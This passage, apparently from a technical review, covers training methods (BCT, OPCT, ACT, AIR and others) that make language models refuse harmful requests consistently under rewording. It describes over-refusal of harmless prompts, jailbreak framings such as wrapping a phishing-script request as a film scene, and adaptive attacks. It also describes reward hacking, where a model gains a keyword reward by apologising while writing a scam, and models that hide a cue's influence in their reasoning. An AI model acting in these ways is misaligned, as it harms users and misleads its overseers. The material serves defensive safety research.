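| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
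| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Fifty examples, only about 0.5 per cent of the data, more than cancelled the damage in every style. Matching the style made the most difference for Shakespearean English, then for legal documents and poems, and it made hardly any for lists. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on news stories or legal documents, the defence also slightly reduced harmful answers across other styles.

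SafeStyle uses rewordings that keep the "refuse" label, but no edits that change it. Its harmless examples show the model that it should answer some requests written in the same style. But the researchers filtered out responses with safety-related content, so those examples contain few alarming topics. A detector of alarming words could therefore separate the requests to refuse from the requests to answer almost perfectly in this data. The defence had little effect on the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, but that doesn't show how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, a well-known test of over-refusal.

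### Testing for over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts whose wording can sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For OR-Bench, released in 2024, Cui and colleagues used language models to generate roughly 80,000 prompts that are meant to seem harmful but be safe to answer. OR-Bench also includes a harder subset of about 1,000 of these prompts, and 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything.

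Both tests are useful after training on rewordings because a model that only detects alarming words would refuse many of their safe prompts. XSTest's unsafe prompts are less demanding. The 36 models that Xiao and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to them only 3 per cent of the time on average, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model will refuse disguised harmful requests.

Neither test measures the flip rate, because neither contains sets of rewordings that share one meaning. A developer can add such sets by writing several versions of each safe and unsafe prompt, and then calculate group accuracy.

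Public tests also lose value once developers train on them. HaloGuard's training sources include about 21,000 prompts listed under the name XSTest, far more than the 450 in the original test. HaloGuard might therefore score high on XSTest only because it has learned that style of prompt. New pairs written by people who have not seen the training data would be a fairer test.

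## Training an assistant to answer a reworded request as it answers the plain one

Labelling every version of a request by hand is slow, and the example answers in a training set go out of date when a company changes its policy. But many assistants already refuse the blunt request for the bank message and go wrong only when someone presents it as part of a story. Their refusal of the blunt request can then serve as the training target for the version framed as a film scene.

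*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, known as BCT, to solve a different problem. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was more likely to choose a multiple-choice answer if the user suggested it, and it then justified that answer without mentioning the suggestion. The researchers sampled the model's reasoning on the plain question, added a suggestion to the question, and trained the model to give its original reasoning.

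The suggested option was random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever option the user suggested. Ordinary instructions, with answers from the same model, made up half the training data and helped preserve the model's general abilities.

The researchers measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. When the cue was a suggested answer, training reduced this gap from 23 to 3 percentage points. The gap also fell to 16 points in a control model trained on its own answers to plain questions, so further training alone explains part of the gain. Across eight kinds of cue not used in training, the average gap fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control.

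Training on many paraphrases of the suggestion shrank the gap for untrained cues by 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single wording. Training hardly affected the model's tendency to change its preference between two texts when their order changed. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because reordering adds no text that the model can learn to ignore. Paraphrasing or reformatting a request adds no separate text either, so success with added stories may not carry over to these changes.

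### Using the model's own refusals

Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to harmful requests, using four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect plain harmful requests and wrap each one in several ways, such as a role play or a long list of harmless requests.
2. Sample the current model's responses to the plain and wrapped prompts.
3. Keep a pair only if the model refuses the plain prompt and answers the wrapped one.
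4. Train the model, in one pass through the data, to give its plain-prompt refusal in reply to the wrapped prompt.

The loss is the one for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, −log p(*y* | *x*), with the wrapped prompt as *x* and the refusal of the plain prompt as *y*. Only the source of the target is new, which makes the selection of pairs important:

| Blunt request | Film scene | What to do with the pair |
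|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | Model writes the message | Keep it, with the refusal as the target |
| Model refuses | Model refuses | Drop it, as there is nothing to correct |
| Model writes the message | Model writes the message | Drop it, as the target would be harmful |
| Model writes the message | Model refuses | Drop it, as training would undo a correct refusal |

Between 830 and 1,330 pairs remained, depending on the model. Nobody had to write a refusal, but someone still had to decide which requests were harmful and which responses were safe. Without that check, consistency training can entrench a model's existing faults, as Africa and Mani (2026) argue in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

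### Why the targets should be fresh

If a company adopts safe completion but trains its next model on thousands of flat refusals it collected earlier, the model will learn to give flat refusals again. Irpan and colleagues call this specification staleness. With BCT, the company can generate new targets by running the plain prompts through its current model. These targets will follow the new policy only if the model has already learned it, so BCT has to come after the training that teaches that policy.

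Old targets can also teach a model to give worse answers, which the researchers call capability staleness, though their evidence for this is mixed. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist suggested answers using targets from GPT-3.5, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. When they used the model's own answers as targets, its accuracy was 89.1 per cent.

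For harmful requests, the old targets came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation behind. MMLU accuracy was almost the same with old and fresh targets, at 84.9 and 85.4 per cent. The model trained on old targets also answered more harmless requests. Fresh targets therefore seem to protect quality mainly when the old ones come from a much weaker model.

### Matching what happens inside the model

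BCT compares only the model's output. Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the internal values a model computes while reading a prompt. At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If *h*ₜ,ₗ is that list at position *t* after layer *l*, the loss is the average over layers and positions of

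‖*h*ₜ,ₗ(wrapped prompt, current model) − *h*ₜ,ₗ(plain prompt, original model)‖².

The values for the plain prompt stay fixed, so training moves the values for the wrapped prompt towards them. The loss doesn't use any responses.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching the model's internal values would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions that included a suggested wrong answer and overwrote its internal values, as it read, with those from the plain question. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent normally. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure to only 65 per cent, so they chose to match every layer.

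Training could not copy this procedure exactly, because matching values at every position made the model's behaviour unstable. The researchers instead matched only the longest run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. That run can include the whole request for the bank message if the film framing comes before it, but may contain only the marker that closes the prompt if the framing comes afterwards. With this restriction, the trained Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for overwriting.

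The restriction matters even more for other kinds of reframing. A paraphrase or translation may share no final words with the original, which leaves almost nothing for ACT to compare. BCT avoids this problem because it can use any two prompts that should get the same response.

### Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash

The researchers used two collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, to measure attack success, the share of wrapped harmful requests that the model answered. They also measured how many harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered, using 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak prompts are written in the style of an attack but ask for nothing harmful.

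| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Targets from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

On average across each pair of tests, BCT reduced attack success from 57.5 to 5.7 per cent, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 93.8 to 75.5 per cent. With ACT, attack success fell to 38.1 per cent and harmless answers to 88.3 per cent. BCT therefore lost about 1 percentage point of harmless answers for every 2.8 points of attack success it removed, and ACT lost about 1 for every 3.5. The harmless tests are too small to rank the methods by this ratio. On XSTest, for example, BCT's fall of 11.6 points represents ten prompts.

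BCT's 25-point fall on WildJailbreak, a difference of about 26 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance, and the training data probably explain it. Every pair that passed the filter had a refusal as its target, so the model could lower its loss by refusing anything with an elaborate framing. Chua and colleagues had avoided a similar shortcut by making some of the suggested answers correct. The equivalent here would be to put the same framings around harmless requests and use the model's helpful answer to the plain request as the target. Irpan and colleagues left out such data to compare the methods in isolation, but expected that adding it would reduce needless refusals.

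The side effects also depended on the model. BCT reduced the attack success rate against Gemma 3 27B on ClearHarm from 76.4 to 11.0 per cent, while the model's XSTest result stayed at 93.0 per cent and its WildJailbreak result fell only from 97.1 to 89.4 per cent.

The two methods appear to change a model in different ways. Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT to resist suggested answers pushed its internal values for plain and wrapped prompts further apart, even as its responses to them became more alike. Using both methods on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

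### Correcting the answers a model gives during training

BCT shows a model good answers that it wrote before training began. It never shows the model what was wrong with the answers it now gives to wrapped prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tried to correct those answers directly. Their method, OPCT, starts with two copies of one model. The student reads the wrapped prompt and writes a response. The teacher, which stays frozen, reads the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response. For each token *y*ₜ, the training signal is

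δₜ = log p_student(*y*ₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(*y*ₜ | plain prompt, earlier tokens).

A positive value means that the student was likelier than the teacher to write the token, and training then makes the token less likely. A negative value makes it more likely. Suppose the student begins its reply to the film-scene request with "Sure" and "here". With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

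| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | ln(0.70/0.02) = 3.56 |
| "here" | 0.80 | 0.50 | ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47 |

Most of the correction applies to "Sure", the token where the student's response departs from a refusal. If the student had begun with "Sorry", to which it assigned a probability of 0.30 and the teacher 0.98, δ would have been −1.18 and training would have encouraged that opening. Averaged over the student's own responses, δ equals the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when student and teacher assign the same probabilities.

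Han and colleagues first tested OPCT on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. On average, three models chose a wrong answer the user had suggested 15.4 per cent of the time before training, 11.2 per cent after BCT and 8.1 per cent after OPCT. But they would have chosen the same answer about 5.7 per cent of the time without any suggestion. The part due to the suggestion therefore fell from 9.7 points to 5.5 with BCT and 2.4 with OPCT, a proportionally larger difference than the overall rates suggest.

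For harmful requests, both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker could make eight attempts at each of 83 requests, revising its prompt up to four times per attempt. The table gives the attacker's success rate and each defended model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

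| Model | Attack success, untrained | BCT | OPCT | GPQA, untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

Han and colleagues describe BCT's 87 per cent figure inconsistently. In their abstract, it is the average rate of successful defence, but in their introduction, it is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded. The attack rates in the table average 9.6 per cent, so BCT defended about 90 per cent of requests. The 87 per cent can therefore only be a defence rate, although it doesn't match the detailed results exactly. The discussion of the results gives lower attack rates, which imply a defence rate of about 95 per cent.

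The scores for gpt-oss-20b also show why attack success should never be reported alone. BCT stopped every attack on this model, but the model could then answer almost no science questions, and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 90.6 to 6.8 per cent.

OPCT did much less damage, but Qwen3 8B still lost 19 points on the science questions and 22 on the mathematics, which is too much to call "minimal". The comparison may also put BCT at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues trained it for five to nine passes over examples built from 100 harmful prompts, at ten times OPCT's learning rate, whereas Irpan and colleagues made a single pass.

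### Whether the film scene deserves a refusal

One of Han and colleagues' examples closely resembles the bank message. The plain prompt is a request for a phishing scam script, which Qwen3 8B refuses. The wrapped prompt is a request for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim and tries to get banking details or passwords. After BCT, the model starts writing the scene. After OPCT, it refuses, which the researchers count as the success.

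Partial compliance is often the right response to a request for a film scene. This prompt calls for convincing dialogue that a real scammer could reuse, but an assistant could write the scene without those lines. The printed extract from the BCT model's response covers only the title and setting, so it doesn't show whether the full scene would have helped a scammer.

OPCT could not have taught the better response here because the teacher's prompt contained only the request for a scam script, with no mention of the film. The probabilities the teacher assigned therefore reflected a refusal. BCT has the same limitation. Both methods treat everything in the wrapper as irrelevant, so they are suitable only for wrappers that do not change the right response.

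Another of the study's experiments suggests a remedy. To teach models to mention hazards, the researchers gave the teacher the user's question plus a relevant safety fact, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for very young children. The student saw only the question. A developer could similarly show the teacher the whole film request with an instruction to write the scene but leave out any usable message. The student would then learn to do this without the instruction. Han and colleagues did not try this with fiction, and it would work only if the teacher followed the instruction reliably.

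### Adding new attacks and harmless prompts

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, October 2026) presents a similar method. The teacher again sees the plain request and the student sees the wrapped one, but the researchers generate new attacks against the current student in every round. They also add a benign anchor, a second loss that keeps the student's answers to harmless prompts close to those it gave at the start of the round.

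The method aims to make a model recover after it has started to comply. In the two-token example, the teacher gave "here" a probability of 0.50 once the response had begun with "Sure", so it offered little correction at that point. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that, from any partial response onwards,

|student's chance of refusing − teacher's chance of refusing| ≤ √(*K*/2),

where *K* is the total divergence between the two over the rest of the response. If *K* is 0.02, the chances differ by at most 0.1. A teacher that refuses 90 per cent of the time after "Sure" then guarantees at least 80 per cent for the student, but one that refuses 30 per cent of the time guarantees only 20. The result applies to an idealised form of the loss, which the actual training approximates.

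After this training, at least one attack succeeded on Qwen2.5 14B for 14 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 44 for an earlier defence and all 100 for the original model. But the model answered 31 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 84 per cent. It refused 68 per cent of harmless prompts containing words that also have an innocent meaning, such as "kill", up from 8 per cent.

The benign anchor prevented an even worse result. After one round of training, Llama 3 8B answered 75.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts with the anchor and none without it. Ordinary chat prompts are evidently not enough to preserve good judgment on harmless requests that contain alarming words. For Llama, the researchers later used harmless prompts that looked harmful for half the anchor, and the final model answered 44 per cent.

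### Matching the verdict but not the words

An assistant can give the same verdict in different words. It might reasonably mention the film when it declines to write the scam message, but BCT trains it to respond as if nobody had mentioned a film. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that after BCT, models that still followed a misleading cue were less likely to mention it. This makes the cue's influence harder to notice in their reasoning.

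Their alternative compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Suppose the behaviour is refusal, and the model refuses the plain request in 90 per cent of samples and the wrapped one in 40 per cent. With *T* equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, each response to the wrapped prompt earns

−(*p*_wrapped − *p*_plain)(*T* − *p*_wrapped).

A refusal earns 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and an answer earns 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero. The reward does not depend on how the model explains itself.

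Imran and colleagues tested this only on multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, using Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. On kinds of cue not used in training, rate matching reduced the cue's influence as much as BCT did for Llama and more than BCT did for gpt-oss-20b, and neither model became less likely to mention the cue. But gpt-oss-20b did become less likely to mention the cue used in training. The method needed only 64 training questions, but 256 sampled responses for each, or 16,384 in all.

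### Matching attention and other internal values

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the idea to two other parts of a model. Attention layers determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and AttCT trains the model to distribute this attention in the same way with and without the wrapper. MLP layers then process each token separately, and MLPCT trains the model to match the values inside these layers across the two prompts. Both methods compare only the text the prompts share. The table gives attack success on 100 ClearHarm prompts.

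| Model | Untrained | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

AttCT halved attack success for both Gemma models but made Qwen3 4B much worse, both on this test and on two others. Qwen3 4B already refused nearly everything, so only 65 prompts passed the filter for its training data. MLPCT barely changed how models responded to harmful requests, although it greatly reduced the influence of suggested answers.

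The results for BCT conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma 3 27B by 65 points on ClearHarm. Gautam and colleagues used different wrappers and less training data, with 65 to 175 harmful prompts per model after filtering, and they trained only a small set of added weights. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so a developer shouldn't assume that BCT will work regardless of the data and settings.

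Matching internal values cannot help when an attacker writes the first words of the assistant's reply, because the prompt is the same with or without those words and its internal values already match. BCT can still train the model to return to a refusal after such an opening, and in these tests it eliminated the effect of these openings.

Training for one kind of consistency can weaken another. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after a user repeatedly rejected its answers, the success rate of attacks against it on ClearHarm rose from 49 to 87 per cent. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

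### Treating opposite political requests alike

Some requests have no plain version but do have a counterpart on another topic. A reader might expect an assistant to treat a request to criticise socialism like a request to criticise capitalism, even though neither is a rewording of the other. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 50 such pairs of topics for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write the same kind of attack on Islam, offering a narrower critique instead.

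The researchers measured whether paired answers matched in tone and framing, and separately whether each answer was helpful. A model can do well on the first measure alone by hedging every answer, which is unhelpful, or on the second alone by arguing for whatever each prompt proposes, which is one-sided.

Training used reinforcement learning with about 500 prompts for each measure. To score balance, a judge placed each answer on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and gave the highest score to answers at the midpoint. The reward was this score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer received a low reward. For the other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

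Qwen3 14B's score for balance rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. On a separate test of whether a model helps both sides or declines both, its score rose from 82 to 98 per cent. The judge model for the main results was different from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned one judge's preferences.

Whoever chooses the pairs makes a political judgment about which topics deserve equal treatment. The left- and right-leaning examples came from a language model, so any imbalance in them would shift the midpoint. Phan and colleagues also covered only single exchanges about American and Western topics.

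### What speaks for each method

BCT is the quickest and simplest method to run. A developer only needs to sample from a model and fine-tune it. Han and colleagues' three BCT runs on harmful requests took about 0.3 hours in total, compared with about 16 for OPCT. BCT is a sensible first choice when the developer knows which framings cause trouble and can put the same framings around harmless requests.

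OPCT has the best evidence of working against an attacker that adapts to the defence, and it damaged other abilities less in the only direct comparison. The two methods were about equal against the fixed attacks, so OPCT's extra computing is easiest to justify for a public assistant that people will keep trying to break. Regenerating the attacks each round may strengthen the defence further, but it causes many more needless refusals. Only a developer who can accept those refusals, or has found a way to prevent them, should use it in its present form.

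ACT and AttCT require access to a model's internal values and prompts that share some text. Gemini lost fewer answers to harmless requests with ACT, but most of the ClearHarm attacks still worked. AttCT is worth trying on a model that BCT fails to improve, with a separate check for each model because of what happened to Qwen3 4B. The evidence for MLPCT comes from prompts that suggest an answer and doesn't yet cover harmful requests.

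Rate matching is the most natural fit for harm judgments, because it can compare verdicts while leaving the model free to explain them. It doesn't require a plain version of every prompt, since the target can be the average rate across a group of rewordings. Nobody has yet shown that it works on refusals. The average can be wrong, as it can for guards trained on paraphrases, so a developer would still need at least one version whose verdict someone has checked.

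## Reinforcement learning that holds every version to a checkable one

Some versions of a request are easier to check than others. A developer can turn the request for the bank message into a multiple-choice question about which reply is best, which a program can grade exactly. The film scene version produces free text, which another model usually has to judge, and style can sway that model's judgment. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using the versions a program can grade as a fixed reference for the rest. Its method corrects a flaw in the older idea that a model should perform equally well in every setting.

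### Equal performance as a training goal

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. Suppose 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 per cent in another's. Keeping the two collections separate, rather than shuffling them together, shows that the link between cows and grass varies, so a model shouldn't rely on it. The method treats each collection as an "environment" and looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. For harm judgments, each kind of framing could be an environment.

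That search is hard to carry out exactly, so the practical version uses a penalty. If *R*ₑ is the risk in environment *e*, meaning the average loss there, training minimises

Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ · (slope of *R*ₑ when the model's output is rescaled)²].

If the slope isn't zero, making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment, so the classifier isn't the best one for it. However, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified kind of data, that a model can have a near-zero penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on inputs far from the training data. A request with an unfamiliar framing could be such an input.

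*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced a simpler penalty, V-REx, which adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

Σₑ *R*ₑ + β · Var(*R*₁, …, *R*ₘ).

In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its label better than its shape did during training, but the link with colour reversed in the test data. A model trained the ordinary way classified 17.1 per cent of the test digits correctly, and one trained with V-REx classified 68.7 per cent correctly. The best possible score was 75 per cent. On four standard benchmarks, the two methods did about equally well.

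V-REx succeeded on the digits by making the model less accurate on its training data, at 71.5 per cent instead of 87.4. The lost accuracy was worth losing because it had come from colour. But the penalty can't distinguish a setting where the model has more to learn from one where the data are simply noisy, and its developers warn that the penalty can make predictions equally bad in every setting. Free-text replies scored by a fallible judge are a noisy setting.

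### How the variance penalty can make the better version worse

Suppose the multiple-choice version of the bank request has a risk of 0.1 and the film scene a risk of 0.5. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so a loss that combines the average risk with the variance is

*L* = ½(*R*_choice + *R*_film) + (λ/4)(*R*_choice − *R*_film)².

Its rate of change with the multiple-choice risk is

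½ + (λ/2)(0.1 − 0.5) = ½ − 0.2λ.

The ½ comes from the average and favours a lower risk. The −0.2λ comes from the variance and favours a higher one, because raising the better version's risk narrows the gap. If λ exceeds 2.5, the variance term wins. With λ = 5, for example, the loss starts at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the model gets worse at the multiple-choice question and that risk rises to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.35 + 0.1125 = 0.4625, although the film scene is no safer than before. (The original V-REx formula adds the risks instead of averaging them, which doubles the limit to 5.)

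This calculation treats the two risks as if training could change each one separately. In a real model, the same parameters produce both answers. Let *c* describe how far the parameter changes that would improve the two versions agree, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, and suppose both versions respond equally strongly. With λ = 5, a small training step then changes the multiple-choice risk in proportion to

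0.5 − 1.5*c*,

so the risk rises only if *c* is below 1/3. If learning to handle the film scene also helps enough with the multiple-choice question, both improve even though λ is above the limit. The reverse can happen too. With λ = 1, well below the limit, the multiple-choice risk still rises if *c* is below about −0.43.

The 2026 paper proves a related result for shared parameters. Above the limit, some change to the model lowers the loss while making the multiple-choice version worse, unless the two directions line up exactly. Training may not make that change.

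### Anchor Invariance Regularization

The proposed correction, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), calls the versions that a program can grade anchors and the others open versions. With one of each, the loss is

½(*R*_anchor + *R*_open) + λ(*R*_open − sg[*R*_anchor])².

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient. Training uses the anchor's current risk to calculate the penalty but treats it as a constant when calculating how to change the model. The penalty therefore does not directly raise or lower the anchor's risk, and the first term still favours lowering it.

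AIR can still raise the anchor's risk indirectly, through shared parameters. With λ = 1.25, it pushes the film scene as hard as the symmetric penalty did with λ = 5, but the anchor's risk now rises only if *c* is below −1/3, rather than 1/3. The anchor also has a known right answer that the model keeps training towards, unlike the plain prompt in consistency training.

AIR's developers combined it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which credits each response relative to the average for its group. Each training step works like this:

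1. Collect the anchors and open versions of one request.
2. Sample three responses to each version and score them.
3. Calculate the usual GRPO credit within each version.
4. For each open version, subtract its average reward from the anchors' average to get a gap, Δ.
5. For each response to an open version, add λ · Δ · *r* · log p(response | prompt) to the objective that training maximises, where *r* is the response's reward.

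GRPO alone does not compare versions. If all three film scenes contain a working scam message and earn the same low reward, each gets a credit of zero, just as three equally good scenes would. The gap Δ adds the comparison between versions. It multiplies the reward because the slope of a squared gap is proportional to the gap, so training pushes harder on open versions that lag far behind the anchors.

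If an open version earns more than the anchors, Δ is negative and the extra term discourages the responses that earned the high rewards. The developers see this as a defence against reward hacking, where a model exploits a judge's mistakes. But a high reward for the open version can also be deserved. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reported average safety scores of 94.94 per cent on open-ended tests and 78.3 per cent on multiple-choice ones. The models are old, and in the researchers' own tests a model passed a multiple-choice question only if it chose correctly in every order of the options. Still, if a model had a similar gap, AIR's extra term would at first discourage good refusals.

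The same study gives a reason to link the two formats. Fine-tuning one model on correct answers to the open-ended questions raised its score on those questions from 85 to 100 per cent, but raised its score on the matching multiple-choice questions only from 17 to 29 per cent. A second model's multiple-choice score fell.

### Equal rewards and equal verdicts

AIR brings the average rewards of different versions together, which is weaker than giving every version the same verdict. In the safety training, a judge model checked each free-text response for ten kinds of harm. A harmful response earned −1, a safe one 1.25, and a safe one that was also constructive 2.5. Correct formatting added 1.25. A model that always gave a curt, well-formatted refusal would therefore average 2.5. So would one that gave constructive refusals 64 per cent of the time and harmful answers 36 per cent of the time,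 since

0.643 × 3.75 + 0.357 × 0.25 ≈ 2.5.

If one version of the bank request got the first treatment and another got the second, the penalty would see no difference between them.

The formatting bonus also brings the total reward for a harmful response in the right format to 0.25. Because this is above zero, AIR's extra term makes that response slightly more likely when the open version lags behind. The term's push towards a constructive refusal is 15 times as strong, so over many samples it still favours refusing. But when all three sampled responses are harmful, it makes harmful responses more likely. The judge's reward also doesn't penalise refusing a request that the model should have answered.

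### Results for Qwen2.5 14B

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B for 3,000 steps on a mixture of safety requests, moral dilemmas and mathematics problems. Every training method used the same groups of prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the open responses in the final tests. The out-of-distribution tests used prompts generated by different models and procedures. The table gives the safety results, with some commercial models from 2025 for comparison.

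| Model | Prompt accuracy, in distribution | Group accuracy, in distribution | Prompt accuracy, out of distribution | Group accuracy, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.23% | 18.27% | 85.05% | 26.47% |
| GPT-5 | 85.28% | 26.92% | 84.07% | 17.65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.17% | 6.73% | 74.02% | 6.86% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 60.96% | 0.00% | 52.70% | 1.96% |
| Qwen with GRPO | 96.92% | 71.15% | 73.04% | 13.73% |
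| Qwen with GRPO and V-REx | 82.15% | 35.40% | 62.25% | 8.82% |
| Qwen with GRPO and AIR | 98.46% | 84.62% | 88.24% | 60.78% |

GRPO alone did well on familiar kinds of prompt but poorly on new ones. Adding AIR raised the number of out-of-distribution requests for which the model judged every version correctly from 14 to 62 out of 102, far more than chance could explain. AIR had a similar effect with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights whole responses instead of single tokens, raising the share of requests with every version judged correctly from 16.67 to 63.73 per cent.

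Gains were less consistent outside safety. With GRPO, AIR raised out-of-distribution group accuracy on moral dilemmas from 14.71 to 47.79 per cent and on mathematics from 40.71 to 61.06 per cent. With GSPO, group accuracy on mathematics fell from 54.87 to 51.33 per cent.

The evidence against the symmetric penalty is weaker than the evidence for AIR. The penalty's out-of-distribution group accuracy was only five requests below GRPO's, which could be chance, although the fall of almost 11 points in prompt accuracy is harder to dismiss. The in-distribution fall from 71.15 to 35.40 per cent is large, but unlike the other models' scores, 35.40 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of requests out of 104. It may be an average of several runs or come from a different set of prompts.

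The results also don't establish that the penalty lowered accuracy by making the anchors worse. The reported accuracies combine anchors and open versions, so a fall in either would lower them. In the simple formula, the penalty favours worsening a version only if λ exceeds 1 divided by twice that version's lead over the average. Total rewards in this experiment ran from −2 to 3.75, so λ would have to be above roughly 0.09, more than 100 times the weight of 0.0008 used for AIR. Unless the symmetric penalty had a much larger weight than that, something other than this incentive must have caused most of the fall in accuracy.

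Average accuracy and group accuracy were best when AIR's weight, λ, was between about 0.0008 and 0.001, and accuracy fell when λ was much larger. The researchers suggest that a strong penalty suppresses differences that a particular version legitimately calls for. Noise in the rewards may also contribute. If a version receives a reward of 0.25 or 3.75 with equal probability, the average of three rewards typically differs from the true value by about 1, so two equally good versions will often appear to differ in quality.

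### Why GPT-5.2's group accuracy was so low

GPT-5.2's in-distribution scores of 84.23 and 18.27 per cent correspond to 876 correct answers out of 1,040 and 19 requests out of 104 with every version correct, which makes ten versions of each request. If errors were independent and every version equally hard, group accuracy would be 0.8423¹⁰, or 18.0 per cent, almost exactly the observed figure.

Scattered mistakes would therefore produce a difference this large between the two scores, so the difference doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.2 is especially vulnerable to reframing. Still, GPT-5.2 got at least one version wrong for 85 of the 104 requests. If the same number of mistakes had fallen on as few requests as possible, only 17 would have been affected.

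The out-of-distribution scores are harder to reconcile. The prompt accuracies correspond to four versions of each of 102 requests, which would mean that GPT-5.2 made 61 mistakes. Even if each mistake affected a different request, at least 40 per cent of requests would be fully correct, but the reported group accuracy is 26.47 per cent. The group scores must cover more versions than the prompt scores or follow a stricter rule. AIR still has an advantage if every model faced the same test, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

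### Training with a reward for saying sorry

The researchers then tried AIR with a deliberately bad reward. They replaced the judge for open versions with a rule that gave full marks to any response containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". They kept exact grading for the anchors. Under the new rule, a response could apologise, write the scam message and still get full marks.

With GRPO alone, the model soon earned nearly perfect rewards, but a stricter judge rated its responses unsafe. With AIR, the model also maximised the keyword reward, but the stricter judge rated its behaviour much better. This is encouraging for developers who suspect their judge has undiscovered faults.

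AIR's formula doesn't fully explain the result. Once the anchors and the open versions both earn the maximum reward, Δ is zero and so is the extra term, whether or not the apologetic responses contain a scam. Any benefit must come from earlier in training, when the rewards still differed. The researchers say that AIR keeps the model's internal representations of open versions consistent with the anchors, but the loss compares only rewards.

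They did measure those representations in the main experiment. The average distance between a version's internal values and the centre of its group was 86.47 with GRPO and 71.54 with AIR. The smaller distance with AIR fits their account, but the distance would also shrink if training drew all requests closer together, including ones that deserve different verdicts. Comparing it with the distance between unrelated requests would help tell the two explanations apart.

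### Other ways to avoid lowering the better version

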